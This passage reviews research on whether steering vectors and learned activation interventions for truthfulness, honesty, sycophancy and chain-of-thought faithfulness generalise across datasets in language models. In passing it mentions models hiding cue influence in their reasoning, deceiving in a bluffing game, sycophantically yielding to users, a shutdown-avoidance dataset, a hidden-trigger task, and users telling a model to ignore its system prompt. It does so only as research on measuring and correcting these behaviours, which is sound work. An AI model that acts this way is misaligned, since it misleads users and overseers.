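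Rimsky and colleagues tested seven behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models. Subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly improved scores on TruthfulQA, an early hint that a vector for one behaviour can affect a related behaviour.

### Steerability and relative steerability

The most thorough test of how CAA vectors generalise comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For each question they compute the logit difference,

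m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, so m is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. They average m over the test questions at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability, s. A slope of zero means the vector has no consistent effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

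To measure transfer, they build one vector in setting A and another in setting B, then compare the two in setting B:

relative steerability = s(v_A on B) / s(v_B on B)

Suppose the average logit difference in setting B changes as follows.

| Vector | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_B, built in B | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| v_A, built in A | −1.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

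The relative steerability is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. Without steering, the odds of the intended answer are about 0.6 to 1. At λ = 1, the native vector raises them to 2.7 to 1 and the transferred vector to 2.0 to 1. Tan and colleagues first scale the vectors to the same length, so the ratio reflects differences in direction, not length.

The ratio becomes misleading when steering has little effect in setting B. Suppose v_B has a slope of 0.05 and v_A a slope of 0.10, and each measurement could be off by 0.05. The relative steerability is 2, which suggests that the transferred vector works twice as well as the native one. But the true ratio could be as low as 0.5, and it has no upper limit because the true slope of v_B could be zero. The ratio can also mislead when both slopes are negative. If both were −0.3, the ratio would be 1 even though both vectors push the model in the wrong direction.

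Tan and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the baseline steerability is below 0.25. This removes most of the noise, but it also limits the ratio to behaviours that can be steered. A behaviour that no vector changes doesn't count as a failure to transfer, so the ratio is best read alongside the slopes.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions written by a language model, covering personality, politics, ethics and attitudes such as a wish to avoid being shut down. The researchers also included TruthfulQA and a sycophancy dataset. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing.

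The vectors were unreliable even on new questions from the same dataset with the same prompt. Tan and colleagues computed a separate slope for each question and found that the slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half the questions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. If the effects on individual questions followed a bell curve, a third below zero would put the average effect at only 0.43 standard deviations. (A wrong-way shift doesn't have to change the answer. It only means that the intended answer became less likely relative to the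 other one.)

Part of the variation comes from the answer tokens. In many of the datasets the options are "Yes" and "No", and Tan and colleagues found that a vector often worked better for one intended answer than for the other. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour, and 1.5 in favour of "Yes" over "No". The logit difference then shifts by 2.5 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour and by −0.5 on questions where "No" does. With equal numbers of each, the average shift is 1.0, even though the vector makes the behaviour less likely on half the questions.

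The effect of steering still depended on which answer token stood for the target behaviour, even though Tan and colleagues had split the training examples evenly between "Yes" and "No" and between "A" and "B". Calibration, the usual remedy for a model that favours one letter, wouldn't help, because it corrects the model's starting preference and not how far steering moves it. Models were usually easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No", but neither "A" nor "B" was consistently easier. The answer tokens explained much of the variation in steering between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

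This matters for transfer because a vector that mainly promotes "Yes" will appear to generalise to any dataset where "Yes" is usually the intended answer. Reporting the effect separately for each answer token would expose the problem. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which proposes a method for steering towards honesty, goes further by separately counting answers that flip in the wrong direction and flips on 40 control questions about topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, whose answers an honesty vector should not change.

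### Prompts that push for or against the behaviour

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by keeping each dataset's questions and adding an instruction to the prompt. For a dataset about whether the model believes that humans are watching it, the instruction stated that the model did or did not believe this. For TruthfulQA, the instruction was to always respond truthfully or always respond untruthfully. In the simpler tests, they built the vector with the standard prompt and applied it when the user's message contained one of these instructions. In the harder tests, they built it with one instruction in the system prompt and applied it with the opposite instruction in the user's message.

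Vectors that worked well with the original prompt usually kept working when the prompt changed. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average effect fell, especially for Qwen, and a few vectors weakened much more than the rest.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for unchanged prompts and 0.59 for changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That seems fair for unchanged prompts, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks, so the model also matters a good deal when the prompt changes.

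Transfer was better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. Relative steerability tended to fall as the gap between the two average logit differences grew, although the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a problem for using steering as a safeguard, since people usually steer a model because it isn't behaving as desired.

The same gap was much more closely related to the direction of the vectors. Its correlation with the cosine similarity between vectors built under the two prompts was −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. The gap therefore predicted fairly well how much the vector's direction changed, but it was only a rough guide to how much steering power the old vector lost.

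These changes are milder than moving from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions, because the questions come from the same dataset and only an added sentence differs. Like the ranking tests of ITI, these tests do not show what the model would write freely.

### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that predict whether a steering vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the overall vector v. The other is how well the two classes of activation separate along v, which they measure as the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

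Low agreement means that the differences partly cancel when averaged. For example, if two questions have differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), each of length 5, their average is (3, 0), which has length 3 and a cosine of 0.6 with each difference. If the differences were (1, 4.9) and (1, −4.9), each of length about 5, the average would be (1, 0) and the cosines only 0.2. When all the differences have the same length, the length of their average, v, is that length multiplied by the average cosine.

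Braun reports this ratio for all 36 datasets. It is around 2 for the easiest datasets to steer (an average cosine of roughly 0.5) and above 4 for the hardest (an average cosine below 0.25). Even where steering works best, the vector only loosely matches what happens on individual questions.

Cancellation also makes v shorter, so λ = 1 gives a smaller push on datasets where the differences point in different directions. This probably explains some of their low steerability. It can't explain shifts in the wrong direction, because a small push in a helpful direction should still help. On the six hardest datasets, steering moved about half the questions the wrong way. On the six easiest, it did so for between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions, depending on how the training prompts were written. The average logit difference on those six rose by 2.1 to 3.2, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer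 by about 8 to 23.

Braun also found that other linear classifiers separated the two classes almost completely, even on datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists for these datasets, because there were 1,000 training activations with 4,096 dimensions each. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes, however they are labelled.

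Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, which used different combinations of filled-in answers, instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The cosine similarity between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly the best, and datasets that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

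Some formats with instructions produced very high directional agreement but no better steering. This is probably because the same pair of instructions appears in every question, which adds the same component to every difference even if it has little to do with the behaviour. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets with a fixed prompt format, but not for choosing between formats. Braun and colleagues measured reliability in only one model, and only on new questions from the same dataset. Steerability before a prompt change correlates with steerability after it, so agreement may also predict transfer, but nobody has shown this directly.

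### Steering for faithful reasoning

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) varied the dataset itself in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and it is unfaithful when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. The researchers added a cue pointing to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The cue could be a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about grading or an unethically obtained tip.

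They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 9B on three datasets: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks). Their main vector was the average activation in reasoning that mentioned the cue minus the average in reasoning that ignored it. Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma 3 12B, and by very different amounts on the three datasets. The results below are for the professor cue, with the vector built and tested on the same dataset.

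| Dataset | Began to mention the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points |

Steering changed almost as many responses on GPQA as on the other datasets, or more, but most of the GPQA changes cancelled out because some responses began to mention the cue while others stopped. The 90% confidence interval for the net change on GPQA includes zero. Counting only the responses that began to mention the cue would have hidden this.

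Nguyen and colleagues then applied each vector in the other settings and arranged the results in two transfer matrices, with a row for each training setting and a column for each test setting. One matrix covered the four cues, all on GPQA, and the other covered the three datasets, all with the professor cue. The values within each column were similar, whichever vector produced them. Values on the diagonal, where the training and test settings match, were on average not much higher than the rest, though they would stand out if each vector were specialised to its own setting.

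The effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with the effect of the test setting's own vector, at 0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets. Its correlation with the transferred vector's effect in its own training setting was only 0.11 across cues and 0.22 across datasets. The setting where a vector was applied therefore predicted its effect much better than how well the vector had worked where it was trained. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU had almost no effect on those datasets but still increased mentions on GPQA.

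The high correlations are partly inflated, because both effects in the first comparison use the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. If the unsteered model happens to mention the cue less often than usual in that sample, both effects look larger. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this overlap by measuring each effect on a different half of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. After a correction for the extra noise in smaller samples, both were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for cues was imprecise. The dataset result also depends heavily on one case, Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, which had by far the largest effect.

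### What a good column can mean

A high value in a transfer matrix can come from a good vector or from a test set that is easy to steer. Suppose three datasets, X, Y and Z, each provide a vector, with the following effects in percentage points:

| Vector built on | Tested on X | Tested on Y | Tested on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Z | 15 | 5 | 1 |

The vector from Z is the worst on every dataset. But a researcher who tested it only on X would report a gain of 15 points, while another who tested the vector from X only on Y would report a gain of 10. A reader comparing the two reports would wrongly conclude that the vector from Z generalises better.

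Relative steerability corrects for this by dividing each effect by the diagonal value in the same column. The vector from Z then scores 15/30 = 0.5 on X, and the vector from X scores 10/10 = 1 on Y. The ratio is misleading in the last column, where the vector from X scores 2/1 = 2 for an effect of only two points.

Even a full matrix of ratios near 1 would show only that the vectors are interchangeable, not why. They might all capture one general property, or the model might respond to almost any steering vector on that test set. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' results fit the second explanation. The vectors they built by gradient descent were almost perpendicular to their difference-of-means vectors, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04 in the setting they compared. Yet on MMLU, all four ways of building a vector raised mentions by 24 to 28 points. Tripling the strength made no difference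 there either, with gains of 28, 26 and 28 points at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

An effect that barely depends on the direction or strength of steering could be a response to any disturbance of the model's activations. Several directions may also lead to the same behaviour, and the effect may have reached a ceiling, since 89% of the steered responses on MMLU mentioned the cue. Steering with random directions would help to decide between these explanations, but the experiments did not test this.

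The MMLU result looks useful in practice. Among responses that chose the cued answer, the share that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%, while the share of all responses that chose that answer rose only from 32% to 35%. On GPQA with the same cue, the first share fell only from 39% to 37%. Most of the extra mentions on GPQA came from responses that had not followed the cue, so they did little to reveal hidden influences.

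The choice of layer complicates comparisons between datasets. Nguyen and colleagues applied each steering vector at the layer where a probe best predicted mentions of the cue, which for Gemma 3 12B was layer 3 for BBH, 10 for MMLU and 15 for GPQA. The differences along the diagonal could therefore be due to the layer as well as the dataset. Across the four cues on GPQA, probe performance had no relationship with the size of the steering effect.

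The 2023 transfer test of ITI is a single row of such a matrix. ITI produced a larger gain on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, but the test had no comparison with directions built on those datasets in the same model, or with random directions. ITI's directions may suit Natural Questions better, or scores on that dataset may just be easier to shift.

### Sycophancy and honesty across settings

The training setting does matter in some cases. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy in conversations where the user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral and then adopts the user's view. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each kind and tested both vectors on both behaviours.

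In Gemma 3 12B the vectors were nearly interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama 3.1 8B the cosine similarity was −0.11, and transfer was much weaker. The table gives the range, in percentage points, over which steering moved Llama's sycophancy rate.

| Vector | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 11 | 59 |

The opinion vector transfers better when each vector is compared with the native vector for the behaviour it is steering. It shifts factual sycophancy by 11 points, half the native vector's effect, while the factual vector shifts opinion sycophancy by 19 points, about a third of the native vector's 59. The factual vector has the larger raw effect, but opinion sycophancy is also much easier to steer in this model.

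Baez and colleagues chose the steering layer by how well a vector worked on its own behaviour, which favours same-behaviour results over transfer, but their probes showed the same contrast between models. In Llama, the probe for factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.91 on its own data and 0.61 on the opinion data, while in Gemma the figures were 0.98 and 0.91. Steering with both vectors at separately chosen strengths also reduced opinion sycophancy in Llama to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector, although the two-vector method has the advantage of an extra strength to adjust.

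These results limit how far Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion extends. Their clearest evidence comes from Gemma 3 12B, the same model in which the two sycophancy vectors were interchangeable. Their training settings also targeted the same behaviour and differed only in the cue or the questions. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) studied another behaviour and found that changing the source of the training examples raised the success of steering on the same test sets from 73% to 99%.

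A transfer matrix is more useful if it includes a vector for a different behaviour, which should have little effect if the test measures something specific. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports this selectivity in three models. A vector for sycophantic agreement increased that behaviour without affecting either praise or agreement with users who were right, and the vectors for those two behaviours were similarly selective.

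Other evidence points the opposite way. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered with vectors built for general roles rather than for sycophancy. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubting or scrutinising characters achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a CAA vector for sycophancy did, although their directions were largely unrelated to that vector's. They also preserved accuracy when the user was right, so they did not simply make the model disagree with everyone. But if a sceptical character works almost as well as a sycophancy vector, a drop in sycophancy on a new dataset is weak evidence that the vector captures sycophancy in particular.

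Tests of honesty and related traits mostly build a vector from one dataset and try it on others. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) built a vector for stated confidence from maths problems alone, and it shifted models' stated confidence in a consistent direction on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. This is good evidence that the vector isn't tied to mathematical notation. However, the vector may still act mainly on how a model reports a confidence figure, a task all the datasets share, rather than on how sure the model is of each answer.

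In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested an honesty direction on a wider range of tasks. They built the direction from 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

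Instead of adding the same vector everywhere, their two new methods change only tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. Let ρ be the component of the activation h along the honesty direction v̂, which has length one, and let m be the boundary. One method replaces h with

h + (t − ρ)v̂ when ρ < m

and leaves it alone otherwise, where t is a target value on the honest side. If m = 0 and t = 2, a token at ρ = −3 moves by 5, one at −1 moves by 3, and one at 1 stays put. The other method reflects the token across the boundary, so that those further on the dishonest side move further. Both should do less damage than a constant push when the model is already behaving honestly.

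The direction significantly raised scores on MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, and reduced deception in a multiplayer bluffing game. These tasks look quite different from confessing to a mistake, so this is one of the more encouraging transfer results for honesty. But Herbster and colleagues did not fit a direction to MASK itself, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain their direction achieved, or whether MASK is unusually easy to improve on.

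## Interventions learned by finetuning, tested outside their training data

A difference of means depends only on activations and their labels, so nothing in its construction checks whether adding it changes the output. A researcher can instead learn the vector from its effect. The vector v starts near zero, the model processes training questions with v added to its activations, and gradient descent adjusts v to reduce a loss such as

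L(v) = −Σ log P(correct answer | question, with h replaced by h + v)

while the model's own weights stay frozen. The gradient passes back through the later layers, so v grows along whatever those layers respond to. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the later layers responded mostly to x, the difference of means was (4, 2) and the probe weights were (1, 2). A learned vector would point almost entirely along x.

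Finetuning the intervention therefore removes one cause of failure, the gap between detecting a property and controlling it. But the loss falls whenever the correct answers become more likely, for any reason. If those answers tend to be cautious or to start with "No", training will find a vector that makes the model more cautious or more likely to start with "No". A difference of means picks up such patterns as a by-product, but gradient descent strengthens them as long as doing so reduces the loss.

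### How LoFiT learns its offsets

Yin and colleagues designed LoFiT to use about as little labelled data as ITI. LoFiT first trains scaling factors for the attention heads, with a penalty on the factors' absolute values that keeps most of them near zero. It then selects the 3% or 10% of heads with the largest factors. They think overfitting is less likely in the first step because scaling can only amplify or suppress what a head already outputs.

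The second step replaces the scaling factors with a learned offset vector for each chosen head. Training sets each vector's length, so the intervention needs no separate strength setting. The finished intervention on Llama 2-7B has 12,288 numbers, 128 for each of 96 heads.

For TruthfulQA, the researchers used a loss called direct preference optimisation, which compares a true answer with a false one:

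−log σ(β[Δ(true) − Δ(false)])

Here Δ is how much the intervention has changed an answer's log probability, and β is 0.5. If the offsets raise the true answer's log probability by 1 and lower the false one's by 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss is very close to what the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA measures, so LoFiT trains almost directly on the score.

How the vector is obtained affects accuracy more than which heads it is added to. On the base version of Llama 2-7B, ITI raised multiple-choice accuracy from 28.4% to 33.4%. Offsets learned at the heads that ITI's probes selected reached 57.1%, and using the heads that LoFiT selected added only one more point. Learned offsets reached 46.6% even at randomly chosen heads.

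LoRA, the most common cheap form of finetuning, changes weights instead. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few parameters. For an input x, the layer's output changes by BAx, so the change depends on the text, while a LoFiT offset is the same for every text. ReFT (representation finetuning) edits activations, but also in a way that depends on the input. Its main version replaces h with

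h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R picks out a few perpendicular directions and W and b are learned. The term Rh is the activation's component along those directions, and the formula overwrites it with Wh + b. On Llama 2-7B, Yin and colleagues trained 4.2 million parameters for LoRA and 2.1 million for ReFT. LoFiT scored higher than both on TruthfulQA, with 56.3% compared with 52.6% for LoRA and 48.6% for ReFT.

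### The transfer test

Yin and colleagues then trained interventions for Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other benchmarks. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they reused the true and false answers that Li and colleagues prepared in 2023. They also tested RED, which learns scaling factors and offsets together without selecting heads. All figures are multiple-choice accuracies.

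| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.7% | 76.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| ITI | 40.0% | 72.7% | 60.6% | 37.3% |
| RED | 54.0% | 74.9% | 63.3% | 35.4% |
| LoRA | 51.3% | 73.5% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| LoFiT | 54.5% | 76.7% | 64.4% | 40.5% |

LoFiT gained 20.8 points on TruthfulQA and between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the other three datasets. It removed 31% of the model's errors on TruthfulQA, 4% on Natural Questions and at most 1% on the other two. The gain on Natural Questions is about 54 questions out of 3,610, or 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent.

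LoFiT clearly did less damage than the other methods, and Yin and colleagues present this as better generalisation. But an intervention that had no effect outside TruthfulQA would have scored almost the same. A truthfulness intervention generalises only if it makes answers on new data truer, and there is little sign that LoFiT did this.

One possible reason is that the offsets make certain wording more likely. Offsets that favoured denials, for example, would change many rankings on TruthfulQA but few on Natural Questions, where neither candidate answer is likely to contain a denial.

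Some of the learned offsets seem to push the model towards particular wording. When Yin and colleagues compared the TruthfulQA offsets with the model's output vectors for each token, a few aligned with the vectors for words such as "actual", "except" and "rarely". Some answers also contain hedges, such as one saying that snakes may stretch out to warm themselves "but this is not a common behaviour". Others correct factual errors. The unmodified model named George Lucas as the director of *Return of the Jedi*, but the model with LoFiT correctly named Richard Marquand. GPT-4 judged 67.2% of the base model's answers true with LoFiT, compared with 35.7% without it, while the share of informative answers fell only from 92.7% to 87.5%.

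The lack of transfer may reflect a difference between the datasets rather than a flaw in the intervention. Llama 2 may repeat a myth even though it has learned the correction, but get a trivia question wrong because it never learned the fact. Even a perfect truthfulness intervention might therefore help on TruthfulQA and do little for trivia. A fairer test would use questions from another source that also invite common misconceptions.

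### Why ITI fell here after rising in 2023

ITI lost between 2.3 and 3.8 points on the same three benchmarks where Li and colleagues reported gains in 2023. The change from their base model to a chat model can't fully explain the different results, because Cheng and colleagues reported gains for ITI on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with this same chat model.

The starting scores may matter more. If ITI mainly made the model's choices more random, accuracy would move towards chance. That fits the rerun, where the model's accuracy started above chance on all three benchmarks and fell on all three. In the 2023 results, added randomness could explain only the gain on Natural Questions, the only benchmark where the base model started below chance.

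The scoring also differs. Yin and colleagues counted how often the true answer ranked first, while Cheng and colleagues measured its share of the probability. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the true answers to two questions have probability shares of 0.55 and 0.05, and an intervention changes both to 0.45. The average share rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while accuracy falls from 50% to 0%. An intervention that only makes a model less decisive could therefore score better on average share and worse on accuracy.

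The set-ups probably differed in other ways, since the newer chat model started 13 points below the old base model on TriviaQA, with what should be the same questions and answers, possibly because the prompts differed. The number of heads may also have contributed to the conflicting results. Li and colleagues used 48 heads, while Yin and colleagues used 32 for ITI in their main experiments and don't state the number for the transfer test. Both groups used a strength of 15, but a strength that suits one model and set of heads may be too high for another. Running both models with the same code, prompts and scoring would resolve much of this uncertainty.

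### Heads selected for another task

Yin and colleagues tested whether heads selected for one task also serve another, as they should if some heads controlled truthful or careful answering in general. They selected heads on one dataset, then learned offsets at those heads for a different one. Besides TruthfulQA, they used CLUTRR, which asks how two characters in a short story are related, and MQuAKE, which asks the model to reason from an invented fact ("Imagine that...").

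On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, all three models tested did significantly better with heads selected for the task itself than with heads selected for another task. Using another task's heads lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B it could be worse than using random heads. On CLUTRR it made little difference. Heads selected for different tasks overlapped by less than a third, although repeating the selection on the same task with another random seed gave nearly the same heads.

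This experiment tests only whether locations transfer between datasets. The researchers learned new offsets for every combination, so it doesn't show whether a finished vector would transfer. MQuAKE is also an odd dataset to pair with TruthfulQA, since it rewards a model for going along with something false. Selecting heads on SimpleQA or Natural Questions and using them for TruthfulQA would better test whether different kinds of factual question depend on the same parts of the model.

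### Holding out categories of TruthfulQA

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, found much stronger generalisation, though to test data closer to the training data. They used LoRA to finetune Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B, on true answers from TruthfulQA. In some runs they left out whole groups of categories, such as all 283 questions on specialised subjects like law, health and economics. Truthfulness on the omitted group improved nearly as much as when they trained on every category.

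"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" explains this generalisation with a hypothesis about training data. Some sources of text on the internet are more reliable than others, and the reliable ones share features such as a formal style. A model could learn to represent these sources as a "truthful persona", and finetuning would then only need to select it. In support of this, finetuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as finetuning on four fifths. The hypothesis covers falsehoods that people commonly write but not those that a model makes up, so it predicts little benefit for ordinary trivia.

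All the categories come from TruthfulQA, so they may share its shortcuts. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often correct. They therefore also tested 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a separate collection of tasks, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the share of answers that human graders judged true.

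| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA | BIG-bench misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (search queries) | 21.3% | 49.2% |

This comes closer to the fairer test, since the questions come from another source but still invite common misconceptions. The improvement shrank from 26 points to 5 (about four questions), well within the margin of error. Training on false answers transferred much better, lowering truthfulness by 23.5 points, about three standard errors. Some effect therefore carries over between the two sets, but the evidence that it can make answers truer is weak. Making a model say false things may be easier because there are many more wrong answers than right ones.

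The TriviaQA row was meant to control for general practice in answering questions. Training on correct trivia answers halved the model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Perhaps the model learned to give a short, direct answer to everything, which works badly when the question contains a false assumption. Training on true answers therefore does not reliably make a model more truthful in general.

### Learned vectors on Gemini

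Alex Turner and Kurzeja repeated the exercise on much larger models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, which are now several generations old. They used a method they call BiDPO to train a vector on 256 TruthfulQA questions, so that adding the vector favoured the correct answer and subtracting it favoured the wrong one. On the first version of Flash, the vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 points, compared with 17.8 for LoRA and 4 for putting the same 256 questions in the prompt.

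The results outside TruthfulQA resembled LoFiT's. A vector trained for a single step on a single question raised the score on TruthfulQA by 10.5 points, but lowered it by 0.7 on Natural Questions and 1.0 on MMLU. Turner and Kurzeja later discovered that the labels in their copy of the hallucination benchmark HaluEval were reversed. The vector had seemed to transfer to part of that benchmark, raising the score from 25% to 56%, but for a two-way choice, reversed labels would mean the score fell from 75% to 44%.

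When Google updated the models, the vector lost its advantage. It still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but prompting with 256 examples and LoRA now both reached 95%. Vectors chosen to preserve other abilities transferred somewhat worse than a prompt with 32 examples. Turner and Kurzeja call the result largely negative and add that TruthfulQA may not measure truthfulness.

### When a weight change is nearly a vector

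Finetuning a model's weights can have nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector. The smallest possible LoRA has one column b and one row a, and adds b(a·x) to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. If a·x is about 2 for every input, this LoRA always adds roughly the steering vector 2b.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that this often happens in practice. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that test for something the training data don't state. In one, the model learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities, then has to name the city. In another, it learns to pick the risky option, then has to describe its own attitude to risk. They recorded the vectors that a single-layer LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.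 These vectors almost always lay along one line, with cosines close to 1 or −1.

Wang and colleagues also trained vectors directly, without LoRA, and these did as well as LoRA or better on the tests for three of the four tasks. Both methods failed on the fourth task, which involved a hidden trigger. They suggest that the model already represents the concept and that both kinds of training work by activating it. This is a plausible account of how a learned truthfulness vector could generalise, if the model has a suitable representation.

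Several directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, so successful transfer is little evidence of which one the model normally uses. For the tasks with codenames, Wang and colleagues compared the learned vectors with the obvious candidate for the concept's direction, the activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename, and found very low cosine similarity. Training again with another random seed also gave a quite different vector.

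Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, show what is lost when a vector replaces a weight change. They multiply the weight change by a strength s and approximate the resulting activation as

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

with the derivative taken at s = 0. Averaging that derivative over many prompts gives a steering vector. The approximation gets worse when s is large enough for the response to curve, or when the derivative varies between prompts.

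Differences in an intervention's effect between prompts matter most on new data. Suppose a·x is 2 on questions about myths and 0.1 on trivia. The LoRA then hardly affects trivia, but a vector averaged over the myth questions shifts activations by 2b on every prompt. Unlike a constant vector, a weight change can therefore have little effect on unrelated inputs. It doesn't always, however. In Yin and colleagues' test, LoRA lowered the TriviaQA score by three points, while the constant offsets didn't lower it.

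*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses a similar approximation to decide where to intervene. Its method comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full finetuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. This accuracy was measured on the trained tasks, and the paper does not examine in any depth how the method performs when the dataset changes.

### Vectors, weight changes and prompts on new instructions

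*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It tests how well they make Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, trained on 144 examples per concept, and tested on new instructions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

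| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Difference of means and probe weights were among the best detectors but steered poorly, as in several of the truth experiments. The poor result in the last row is more surprising, because that vector was trained directly on the task loss. The training recipe seems to have been the problem. In a follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the steering strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings. With the same kind of loss, the learned vector's score at one layer of the smaller model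 rose from 0.072 to 0.663.

With a further improvement to the loss, a single learned vector outperformed the weight changes on larger models. On Gemma 3 27B it scored 1.269, compared with 0.982 for LoRA and 0.436 for ReFT, although a prompt still did better, at 1.547. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate directions, had done badly in *AxBench*. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought them close to LoRA by using labelled data to choose among the directions. Rankings on this benchmark therefore depend on how much care goes into each method.

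None of this is a strict frozen transfer test, because the researchers chose the steering strength for each concept using other instructions from the same collection. The follow-up came closer with a harder test, in which the model had to obey a rule while users explicitly told it to ignore its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). On Gemma 3 27B, steering against the forbidden behaviour scored 0.734, while stating the rule in the system prompt scored 0.275. An added vector isn't text, so a user can't simply tell the model to disregard it.

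### Learning to spot errors in one dataset

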